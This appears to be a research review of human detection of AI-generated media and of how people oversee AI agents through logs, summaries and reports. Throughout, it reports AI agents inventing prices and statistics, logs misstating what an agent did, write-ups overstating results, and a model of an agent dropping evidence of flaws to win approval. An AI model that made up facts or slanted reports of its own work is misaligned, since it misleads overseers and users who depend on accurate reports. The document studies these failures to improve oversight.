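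Curation probably also affected the results on display time. The researchers rejected images that looked wrong at first glance, so the flaws that remained took longer to notice. With unselected images, people would probably have scored above 72% at one second and gained less from the other nineteen. A forger who makes a dozen images and publishes the best one filters out obvious flaws in the same way. An AI agent that made several attempts at a task and submitted the one that looked most convincing would likewise remove the cues that a hurried reviewer relies on.

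### Newer generators

Researchers have since tested people on newer fakes, including still images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) let 165 website visitors judge photographs and Midjourney images at their own pace. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 40 faces to 172 adults aged 18 to 30.

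*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed 973 Americans silent video clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) gave 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them wholly or partly made by AI. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) paid crowd workers to make 960 judgments of clips that had sound and came from two research collections.

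| Study | Fakes | Viewing | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | Hand-picked images of men and women | Own pace, 7 seconds on average | 0.2 | +0.05 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Firefly faces | 2.75 seconds | 0.85 | +0.24 |
| Xue and colleagues | Silent video | Clip on a loop | 0.66 | +0.02 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent video | Unlimited replays | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Soprano and colleagues, first collection | Video with sound | Clips of about 7 seconds | 0.6 | +0.4 |
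| Soprano and colleagues, second collection | Video with sound | Clips of about 56 seconds | 1.1 | +0.2 |

Xue's and Ivory's teams report d′ and c directly. The sign of Ivory's c is reversed here because that team treated "real" as the signal. The other values are calculated from the published error rates. All the d′ values are below the 1.5 that people reached in five seconds with images from 2024, and most of the c values show a bias towards answering "real".

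Better generators are the obvious explanation, but they may not be the only one, because the studies also differ in other ways. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, so the average accuracy of 54% is for hard cases. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) raises the possibility that viewers also change, learning new cues as they see more AI images.

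Newer fakes can be easier to spot than older ones. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well 524 people could tell real faces from fakes. Each person saw fakes from only one of five generators. Before any training, people judged 57% of faces correctly when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a model from 2020, 78% when they came from OpenAI's GPT-5, and 89% when they came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024. The two newer generators tend to give faces an overly perfect look that people notice at once, whereas the older ones make small local errors. StyleGAN3, for example, often leaves tiny oval or diamond-shaped patterns in the skin that are hard to see at normal size but clear under magnification. Without a way to zoom in, a viewer could look for a long time and still miss them.

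In other fakes there may be hardly any cue left to miss. Sarfraz's viewers could replay every clip as often as they liked. They recognised 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a text prompt. They also wrongly flagged 36% of the real clips, so the d′ was about 1.2 for the animated stills and 0.2 for the Veo 3 clips. Replays were available for both, so a shortage of time is unlikely to explain the difference. More looking helps only while the item still contains something diagnostic that the viewer has yet to find. (Each technique used a different generator, so the results don't show whether the technique or the generator made the Veo 3 clips so convincing.)

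None of these later studies assigned viewing times at random, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of viewing time than Kamali's experiment. Pavão found that quick answers were close to guesses and slower ones were more accurate, but this may be because careful people both take longer and judge better. Ivory's team found that people beat chance with only 2.75 seconds per face, and suggests that longer viewing might not add much. But they tested only one duration, and Kamali's visitors were five percentage points more accurate with five seconds than with one.

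### More viewers instead of more time

If one person misses a flaw, another might see it. Soprano and colleagues had ten workers judge each clip and took the majority verdict. In the first collection, individual workers missed 55% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 22.5% of the real clips, a d′ of about 0.6. The majority missed 72% of the fakes and wrongly flagged one of the twelve real clips, a d′ of roughly 0.8, though this estimate is uncertain with so few real clips. Ten independent judges with a d′ of 0.6 could in theory have reached about 2.

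The workers tended to miss the same fakes, so their votes were partly redundant, as correlated cues are. Voting mainly made the crowd less likely to flag any clip. When Soprano's team gave more weight to workers who had done well on other clips, the crowd caught 36% of the fakes instead of 28%, but it also flagged three of the twelve real clips.

Ivory's participants showed little evidence of a general talent for spotting fakes. They judged 40 voice recordings in addition to the faces, and half of the recordings were clones made with a commercial tool. Their average d′ was 0.20 for voices and 0.85 for faces. Skill with faces did not significantly predict skill with voices, and differences in one score accounted for only 2% of the differences in the other.

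This is weak evidence that skill with faces and skill with voices are unrelated. With each person judging 40 recordings, chance alone would give d′ scores a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the actual figure for voices was 0.45, so there was hardly any measurable difference in voice skill for face skill to predict. Still, it would be unwise to choose someone to check voices because they are good with faces.

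People's confidence is a poor guide to who is good at the task. In Ivory's study, those who felt sure about faces usually felt sure about voices too, though they did much worse on voices. Among Xue's participants, the least accurate quarter judged 45% of clips correctly and reported an average certainty of 62%, while the most accurate quarter judged 82% correctly and reported 67%.

### Training and feedback

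Training may help viewers find cues they would otherwise miss. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies from before 2024 and found that attempts to improve detection had mixed results. Guo's experiment, which compared two kinds of training, suggests one reason. Half of the groups watched a five-minute video about flaws common to several generators, then answered ten practice questions. The other groups watched a shorter video and answered five questions, both about the one generator whose fakes they would face.

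For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the specific training raised accuracy on single faces from 89% to 97%, while the general training lowered it from 88% to 81%. For GPT-5, the specific training raised accuracy from 82% to 94%, and the general training made almost no difference. The groups tested on StyleGAN3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 also became more likely to call real faces fake after the general training. They had probably learned to look for signs that these generators rarely produce and that real photographs sometimes seem to show.

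Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found a similar weakness in untrained viewers, who react to visible oddities whether or not they are signs of a fake. A faint ghost image laid over genuine footage made an educational talk less credible, just as deepfake artifacts did in another of their experiments.

Five months after Guo's training, 342 of the participants took the test again, and accuracy had not fallen significantly in any group. The retest used the same pictures, but participants did about as well on a set of new ones. The specific training requires knowing which generator to prepare for, and someone who comes across a suspicious picture online seldom knows that.

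Guo and colleagues also showed people pairs of faces, one real and one fake, and asked which was real. For fakes from GRAM-HD, a generator from 2023, accuracy before training was 72% on single faces and 79% on pairs. Signal detection theory predicts this rise even if people see nothing new in either face, because they can pick the less suspicious of the two. Results for the other generators were within about four points of the theory's predictions. The researchers recommend that interfaces show an authentic image for comparison, but the advantage measured here depends on knowing that exactly one of the two faces is fake, and a reviewer with a single piece of AI work has no such guarantee.

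In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 participants judged 40 videos from each of two older deepfake collections, learned the right answer after each judgment, and then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one collection and from 60% to 68% on the other.

Hashmi's team leaves open whether people had become better at telling real videos from fake ones or only more willing to answer "fake". The reported error rates suggest both. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.7 to 1.0 on the first collection and from 0.5 to 1.0 on the second, while the criterion for answering "fake" fell from about 0.3 to 0.2 on each. Because people saw the same videos both times, the higher d′ may reflect memory of the answers, and it does not show how they would do with new fakes. Their memory was evidently poor, since they still got about a third of the videos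 wrong and changed nearly a fifth of their correct first answers to wrong ones.

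## A web agent's work shown as steps, a flowchart or a list of requirements

A reviewer sees what an AI agent did during twenty minutes on the web only through a display that someone has designed, whereas a photograph is fully visible on the screen. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it while it works and reviewing the result afterwards. People who hand over a task so they can do something else depend mostly on the final review.

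*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, run at Microsoft Research, of how to display an agent's work so that users can check it. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser and can run code and save files.

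### Three tasks and a full list of steps

Magentic-UI's standard display lists the steps of the plan, every action under each step, a summary of each group of actions and a final answer, with screenshots alongside. In the first study, participants had the agent work on three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, saving a list of tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and working out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Even so, the final answer was wrong in ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task, five of the ten at the recipe task and one of the nine at the pizza order.

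The most common fault in the aquarium task was that the agent made up an estimate for the price of a youth ticket when it couldn't find the real one. This happened to six participants, three of whom noticed.

Such a guess is easy to miss because the final answer is an amount of money, and a total that includes a sensible guess looks as plausible as one that includes the real price. Several participants concentrated on the final answer, and others opened the log only when the answer looked wrong, so a plausible total gave them no reason to look for a guess. Most participants also found the log wordy or repetitive. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them arrived at the right amount.

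The answer also depended on choices that the request left open. The aquarium's prices change from day to day, and residents of Washington State pay a different rate. The agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching then. The researchers counted a default choice like this as an error only if the participant had specified something else. A stricter count might have found more than ten wrong answers out of twelve.

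In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant read the log and believed it. The log consisted largely of descriptions the agent had written, although an agent's log may be harder to embellish than its summary. The participant could have found the error by glancing at the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

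### Three shorter views of finished tasks

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin's team designed three compressed views:

- The flowchart has a box for each important action and arrows for their order.
- The cited summary explains the answer in a short text, and clicking on an underlined phrase opens the screenshot that supports it.
- The list of requirements and assumptions has two parts. Requirements are conditions that a correct answer must meet, such as looking only at Friday trains when the user asked about Friday, and each has a tick if the agent met it. Assumptions are choices that affected the answer but that nobody had specified, such as that museum members will bring no guests.

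The flowchart is a process view, which shows what the agent did. The list is an outcome view, which compares the answer with the request. The cited summary does some of each.

Participants looked at a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct, or said they had too little information to tell. The full log was always available. Eight of the participants had been in the first study. The tasks came from AssistantBench, a collection of realistic web tasks with known answers, and each view had two wrong answers and one right one.

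| View | Wrong answers caught | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

With the log-linear correction, these figures give a d′ of about 0.9 for the flowchart, 0.9 for the cited summary and 2.1 for the list. The cited summary's lead over the flowchart may therefore be due to reviewers being more ready to doubt the work rather than better at telling sound work from flawed. But each false alarm rate comes from a single task, so the d′ values are very rough.

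A more serious problem with the comparison is that each view had its own three tasks, so the views may differ only because some errors were easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The interface never changed, but the share of people who found and fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A different choice of tasks could therefore easily produce a gap of 26 points between two views.

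The scoring was also uneven. "Too little information" counted as correct for both wrong answers in the cited summary, but for only one of the two in each other view. This probably inflated the cited summary's score.

The list itself may not be the only reason its readers caught errors. They spent about two minutes longer on each task and consulted the full log eight times, compared with four times for readers of the flowchart and twice for readers of the cited summary. One participant found the list so confusing that they mainly checked the log instead. The list may have helped partly by sending people back to the log, which would still make it useful as a summary.

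### Why a sensible plan persuades

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they would have approached the task similarly.

A good plan helps reviewers tell sound work from flawed work only if flawed work tends to come from worse plans. Magentic-UI made many of its errors in carrying out steps rather than in choosing them. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent went to the right site but did not scroll down to the appetizer section, even though its heading was visible. A flowchart of that search could look the same as one of a successful search. A reviewer who asks "is this how I would do it?" would then answer yes in both cases, much as readers of the political transcripts found that a fake speech sounded like something the president would say.

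The flowchart was more useful when the plan itself had a gap. One task was to find hikes in Yellowstone that people with children had recommended. A participant rejected the agent's answer because no step checked whether the people recommending the hikes had children. A process view can reveal that a necessary step is missing, but it gives little evidence of whether the agent performed the other steps properly.

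Visible evidence could also be falsely reassuring. One participant accepted a wrong answer because every criterion they could think of had supporting evidence. Others did not open all the screenshots when a claim had several.

Leaving out the process also caused problems. Some people who used the list felt lost without the order of events, and one complained that the context was "very torn apart". Participants ranked the full log last on average when asked which display they preferred. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put the log first.

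### An overview on top of the log

The third study tested an interface that combined the list with the full log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new interface, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of tasks with interfaces across participants, which removed the main weakness of the second study.

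The new interface added a short summary with citations and a list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Icons beside each item linked to the exact passage in the log, screenshot or piece of code. Participants could use the browser freely and had about five minutes per task.

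| | Ordinary log | Log with overview and links |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the accuracy and confidence averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. People caught no more wrong answers with the new interface than without it. Their accuracy improved only because they rejected two fewer right answers, which also accounts for the whole rise in estimated d′ from 1.4 to 2.2.

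With twelve people, this is weak evidence that the interface makes no difference. If each judgment is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the change in hit rate runs from about 28 percentage points worse to 28 points better. The paper reports a standardised effect on accuracy of 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, which is consistent with either moderate harm or a large benefit. The effect on the time taken to catch an error is −0.65, and its interval just includes zero. The clearest of the three results is the effect on confidence in wrongly accepted answers, which is 0.85 with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, though it rests on 11 judgments with each interface.

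The rise in confidence also removed a possible way to catch mistakes. With the ordinary log, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one (3.6 against 5.0), so an organisation could have sent doubtful approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, people were as confident in their wrong approvals as in their correct ones.

### Green check marks and borrowed confidence

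The green check marks probably contributed to this. The researchers placed them by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that was wrongly logged as met still got a green mark. The mark added no evidence to the agent's claim, but it looked like the result of an inspection. One participant said that with a check mark the system "just seems like it's 100% confident".

Everything in an answer can also meet the requirements even though the answer is incomplete. One task asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive posts at their companies when they joined. The agent named one person, but the correct answer has three. A reviewer could confirm that this person met every requirement without learning that two others were missing.

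Grunde-McLaughlin's team did not test the interface without the marks, so we don't know how much of the effect they caused. They are unlikely to be the only cause. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested an interface that picks out the web pages an agent's answer is based on and highlights the relevant parts, but does not tick off requirements. Fourteen people each checked four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary display of the answer and its source links. Both gave access to a step-by-step log. With the highlighting interface, average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

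*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links claims in an AI's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. The interface lowered people's trust in the AI but did not significantly change their confidence or how much they relied on it. The researchers suggest that trust may have risen among people who valued being able to verify claims and fallen among those who saw the AI's errors through the interface.

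In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study, the defective code passed a set of automatic checks, which was a reassuring sign. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions, so a pass was little evidence about other defects. Even so, people left 43 of the 71 hidden defects unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. When the checks visibly failed, people readily saw that something was wrong, which prompted them to look closely.

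### Workflow diagrams and the errors they reveal

A flowchart did badly in the Microsoft studies, but a more detailed diagram has since done fairly well. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Trace2Flow, which turns the record of a finished task into a diagram of connected steps. Users can inspect each step's inputs and outputs and rerun the step. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed some tasks with the diagram and others with only a chat display, which showed the request, a progress checklist and the results.

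People understood the process better with the diagram than with the chat display. They recalled 94% of the agent's main steps instead of 78%, and answered 82% of questions about the process correctly instead of 57%. In 65% of sessions, they also correctly judged that the agent had not completed the task properly, compared with 30% for the chat display. But the improvement in these judgments depended heavily on which error the agent had made.

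| Error | Caught with chat display | Caught with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of news articles went to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The agent never made a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent saved old customer reviews again with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The first two errors changed the shape of the diagram, with arrows leading to the wrong destinations or a branch missing. The repeated reviews showed up only as a missing connection between the old reviews and the step that should have filtered them out, which most people overlooked because it was so small. The fictional place in the CV left no trace in the diagram. Someone could fully understand that the agent had read three CVs, compared them with the hiring criteria and filled in a spreadsheet, and still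 not know that one of the addresses was invented.

Every task that people reviewed contained an error, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The diagram may have made people more suspicious as well as better at finding errors.

The results are compatible with the flowchart's poor performance. Wu and colleagues compared their diagram with a display that gave much less information about the process, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared their flowchart with other summaries, all backed by the full log. Trace2Flow's users could also open the data behind a step or rerun the step to gather new evidence.

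The participants who did best used the diagram as one source among several. Those who compared sources, such as the request and the output, judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who looked only at the output did so in one of ten, and the two who looked only at the diagram both judged incorrectly. Participants chose how to check, so part of the difference may be that more careful people tended to compare sources. But a quick look at the output could miss problems. One participant counted three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, and concluded that the task had worked.

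### Summaries that hide errors and logs that are too long

These studies suggest two explanations for missed errors. Summaries may hide mistakes in execution, in which case reviewers need more detail, or the log may be too long to use, in which case they need less.

The flowchart supports the first explanation in principle, because the same boxes can describe a careful search and a careless one. But the second Microsoft study had no group that saw only the log, so it cannot show that any summary was worse than the log. The third study did make that comparison, and people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers both with and without the overview. The overview did not measurably reduce detection there, but people who had it could also read the log.

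There is good evidence that the steps reviewers need are hard to find in a web agent's full log. Zhang and colleagues labelled the steps a person would need to verify the answer in the records of 96 web tasks. An average record had about twelve steps, of which three were needed. The rest were steps such as loading home pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches. When HANSEL took people straight to the relevant pages, they reached correct answers in 130 seconds on average instead of 168.

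So far, though, the length of the log has had a clearer effect on how long people take than on what they miss. If length were the main reason for missed errors, pointing people to the evidence should have greatly reduced them. But people dealt correctly with 68% of the agent's wrong answers with HANSEL and 61% without it, a difference of two judgments out of 28. The overview in the third Microsoft study also saved time without raising the number of errors caught.

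This may be partly because participants in both experiments could use a browser. Many redid some or all of the task themselves, which took longer but let them get around a poor display. Grunde-McLaughlin's team suspects that this reduced the difference between the two conditions. Several of the team's participants said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life. For a reviewer who will not or cannot redo the work, a long log may well lead to more missed errors.

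Neither remedy helps reviewers catch an error when the necessary evidence is not in the record. If the agent never looked up two of Apple's directors, neither the full log nor a perfect summary of it will contain their names. One participant trusted that the agent had searched thoroughly but could not confirm it, saying, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." To find such an omission, a reviewer needs a source that the agent did not use, or at least a list of what it looked for and where.

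### Choices that nobody specified

An agent often has to choose between several reasonable interpretations of a request, and the user may never learn that there was a choice. The list of assumptions is meant to show these choices. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that people noticed and questioned such decisions only after the agent had acted on them. Before work begins, its system therefore drafts an editable list of decisions, such as what to do with missing values. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes a tool that shows an agent's decisions beside its work, and one user said it had revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about".

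Participants in the Microsoft studies liked having the assumptions listed, and two used them to find errors. But a list has to be complete to be trustworthy. When it contained few or no assumptions, two people worried that something was missing. Listing an assumption also doesn't show how much depends on it. For example, "Assumes the family is not resident in Washington" is more useful with the price for residents beside it.

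Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested displays that include such alternatives. They begin with the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The agent assumes that the children are state residents. The teacher checks the price against the website and finds it correct, but has to pay a surcharge on arrival because the resident price doesn't apply to this group. A more capable agent could make the same mistake, because the request doesn't say whether the children are state residents.

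In a preregistered experiment, 48 people with some statistical training estimated the answer to a research question, then saw AI-generated analyses of the data and estimated again. For one question they saw a single analysis, and for another they saw three or nine, each based on different but defensible choices. The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards an extreme result, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. Seeing several analyses reduced this shift by about 0.28, but people took over two minutes longer and found the task more demanding. Nine analyses had little advantage over three.

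People seldom thought of alternatives unaided. Only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis when asked what they would try next. A reviewer who sees one path through a task is therefore unlikely to think of others. The experiment probably overstates the everyday benefit, since an agent's single answer will not always be the most extreme one. Its results also cannot be scored as hits and false alarms, because none of the analyses was simply wrong.

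### An overview that leads to the evidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose combining the summary and the log. Their interface keeps all the detail and puts above it a short overview of whether the answer meets the request, with each item linked to the exact place in the record that supports it. Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the invented address in the CV, and recommend linking every step in a diagram to its input and output data.

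The interface in the third Microsoft study already had these links, and it made people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors. The links make checking easier, but a reader who has seen a row of green marks has little reason to click them. One remedy would be to show a green mark only after something other than the agent has confirmed the requirement, and to label the agent's own claims as claims. Grunde-McLaughlin's and Zhang's teams also suggest "cognitive forcing", making people engage with the evidence before they can accept an answer, but neither team has tested it in its interface.

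A link is also more useful if it leads to the source itself. HANSEL opens the live web page with the agent's filters and search terms in place. A screenshot would show a user that the agent had searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, but on the live page the user can also correct the location and get the right results.

Such an overview depends on software that finds the right evidence. The Microsoft researchers prepared their links and annotations by hand. HANSEL does this automatically and found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. Missing the other 14% is especially risky in an interface that encourages people to look only at what it has selected.

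These experiments also lasted about an hour, and participants knew their job was to find mistakes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made it more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether their corrections had any effect, because they rarely saw the assistant change in response. The researchers concluded that no change to the interface could make up for this lack of visible effect.

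## Research reports that AI agents summarize for their readers

An AI system's research report is a compressed view that the system has made of its own work. In the web-agent experiments, by contrast, researchers designed the compressed views and tried to make them faithful. "Deep research" systems search the web and write long reports with citations. Their findings pass through several agents before reaching the reader, and each agent can drop evidence or add a claim that no source contains.

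Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such mistakes to individual agents in three systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these were the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of research questions. All three divide the work similarly. A searcher shortens the web pages it finds, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator directs the others and produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report for the orchestrator to edit.

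### What counted as a mistake

Comparing a finished report with its sources can reveal an unsupported claim, but not which agent introduced it. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compared each agent's sentences only with the material that this agent had received. Under this rule, an agent that faithfully repeats an error from its input has made no mistake. GPT-5 mini acted as the judge. It set aside sentences that needed no citation and tested the rest for four mistakes in order, stopping at the first one it found:

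- Hallucination: the agent's input does not fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of passages that had no citation.
- Uncited output: the input had citations and the agent dropped them. AI-Q's orchestrator repeated a point from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, for example, without the link to the letter.
- Insufficient citations: the sentence has citations, but not all the ones it needs. A researcher agent wrote that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release that contains only the first figure.

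"Hallucination" is broader here than in everyday use because it can include true sentences. One such sentence, about food safety in Japan, made points that appear in the paper it cites but not in the notes the orchestrator was working from. Passages that a searcher had copied word for word were checked only for whether the whole page supports them. A copied passage can fail this test if it leaves out context that changes its meaning.

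People labelled 50 of AI-Q's sentences in the same way, and the automatic labels matched theirs 76% of the time. That agreement is high enough to distinguish a mistake rate of 4% from one of 62%, but small differences between agents are unreliable.

### One page or several

The table shows the share of sampled sentences or passages that contained a mistake, across 20 research questions.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
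|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: passages copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher: written summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher: written answer from several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher: notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter: draft | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator: final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

AI-Q's searcher makes very few mistakes when it copies from one page, but very many when it writes an answer from three. A commercial search service composes each of these answers from the top three results for a query. Copying is easier than writing, so the number of pages isn't the only reason for the difference. But MS-Agent's searcher also writes its summaries, one page at a time, and made a mistake in only 0.9% of sentences.

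Weak models cannot explain the whole difference either. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano, its weakest model, for the one-page summaries. Its researcher and reporter use the stronger GPT-5 mini to combine material, and made mistakes in about half of their sentences. TrajectoryKit runs the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, in every role, and its mistake rate rose from 14.9% for one-page summaries to 50% for notes and 92.5% for final reports.

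The scoring favours agents that work from one page. Such an agent has only one source to cite, and the method supplies that citation automatically, so citation mistakes are practically impossible. Counting only hallucinations removes this advantage, but the gap is still wide. Hallucinations affected about 43% of the sentences by MS-Agent's researcher and 48% of those by its reporter.

Combining sources is harder than summarizing a single page because a sentence that joins two facts makes a claim of its own, which can be wrong even when both facts are reported correctly. For example, one page may give the size of PwC's investment and another the share of income it represents. The writer has to check that both pages refer to the same investment, avoid filling any gap with a plausible guess, and cite both pages.

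Stronger models seem to hallucinate less. AI-Q's orchestrator, which ran on GPT-5.2, hallucinated in roughly 10% of its sentences, compared with 56% for the researcher agent, which ran on a much smaller model. Most of the orchestrator's mistakes were lost or incomplete citations. Hirsch and colleagues did not swap the models between roles, so the effects of model and task cannot be fully separated.

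### Invented claims with real citations

The cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent's figure is low partly because its reports sometimes cite the system's internal notes, which readers cannot open. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator tended to invent precise statistics and cite real sources for them. Yet TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on the benchmark's measure of quality, so a good score is weak evidence that the cited sources support a report's claims.

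One chain of errors in AI-Q began with an article about a new US Space Force office for activity near the Moon. The search service's answer added that the office would share its tracking data through joint databases, though none of the retrieved pages said so. The researcher agent repeated the claim and attached the links it had been given. The orchestrator summarised the researcher's notes faithfully, so the invented commitment reached the report with three links to real articles. A reader who treats links as a sign of sound work would trust this claim more than a true one without links.

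In a second chain, the researcher invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud, including commands that do not exist. Trying those commands would have been the easiest way to expose the false claim, because they would have failed. The orchestrator's summary kept the claim but left out the commands, referring only vaguely to "scheduled bounds on node pools via managed capabilities".

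Hirsch and colleagues attribute 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, although it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the researcher. Their method works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

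They also tried two fixes on AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with the copied passages, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. On a set of 50 questions, each fix raised the share of supported claims from about 64.5% to just under 70% without lowering the quality score. The standard errors are around four points, so the gains are promising but not certain. Replacing the notes is the more interesting fix because it removes a stage of summarising.

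### What three summaries leave of one flaw

A small example shows why the number of stages matters. Suppose that an AI system has run an experiment on the wrong data, and that this is plain to anyone who reads the log. The system condenses the log into notes, the notes into a draft and the draft into a report. If each stage keeps the evidence of the flaw with probability 0.8, the reader sees it with probability

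0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

Each stage looks fairly reliable, but about half of such flaws never reach the reader.

When a summary loses details at random like this, a flaw that leaves two separate traces in the log is more likely to show up, since at least one trace survives 76% of the time if the losses are independent. A report that doesn't mention a flaw is also some evidence that the experiment doesn't have it. If 5% of experiments have the flaw, such a report lowers the probability to about 2.5%.

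The stages of a real pipeline are not independent, and some of them may help. If AI-Q's researcher and orchestrator made mistakes independently, and a claim held up only when both had handled it correctly, the sources would support about 20% of the claims in its reports. The measured share was almost three times as high. The orchestrator probably picked out the better-supported parts of the researcher's notes, and it could also consult a list of verified sources.

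Now suppose the agent writing the final report selects what to include in order to win approval. It keeps the flaw with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8, so the reader sees it only 6% of the time. Omissions are no longer random, because they depend on what each fact reveals. A second trace of the flaw offers little protection, since the agent has the same reason to drop both. A report that mentions no flaw is also weak evidence that the work is sound, because it lowers the probability of a flaw only from 5% to 4.7%. A reader who assumes that omissions are random will put that probability at 2.5%.

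An author can also be selective in the analysis itself, before writing anything. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers received structured summaries of statistical analyses by AI agents and found no major methodological error in most of them. The paper warns that a researcher could therefore steer an agent towards a preferred conclusion using only reasonable choices. The reader would then be no better off than the people in *Agentic Path Maps* who saw a single, extreme analysis.

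### Write-ups that overstate the results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes selective reporting of this kind in a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with those of a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

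The write-ups of Fable 5's and Sol's techniques both reported improvements and described new mechanisms in detail, but Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. The figure was 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of the method that complied with the rules. The new mechanisms had little effect, and the write-ups barely mentioned the existing methods the models had drawn on.

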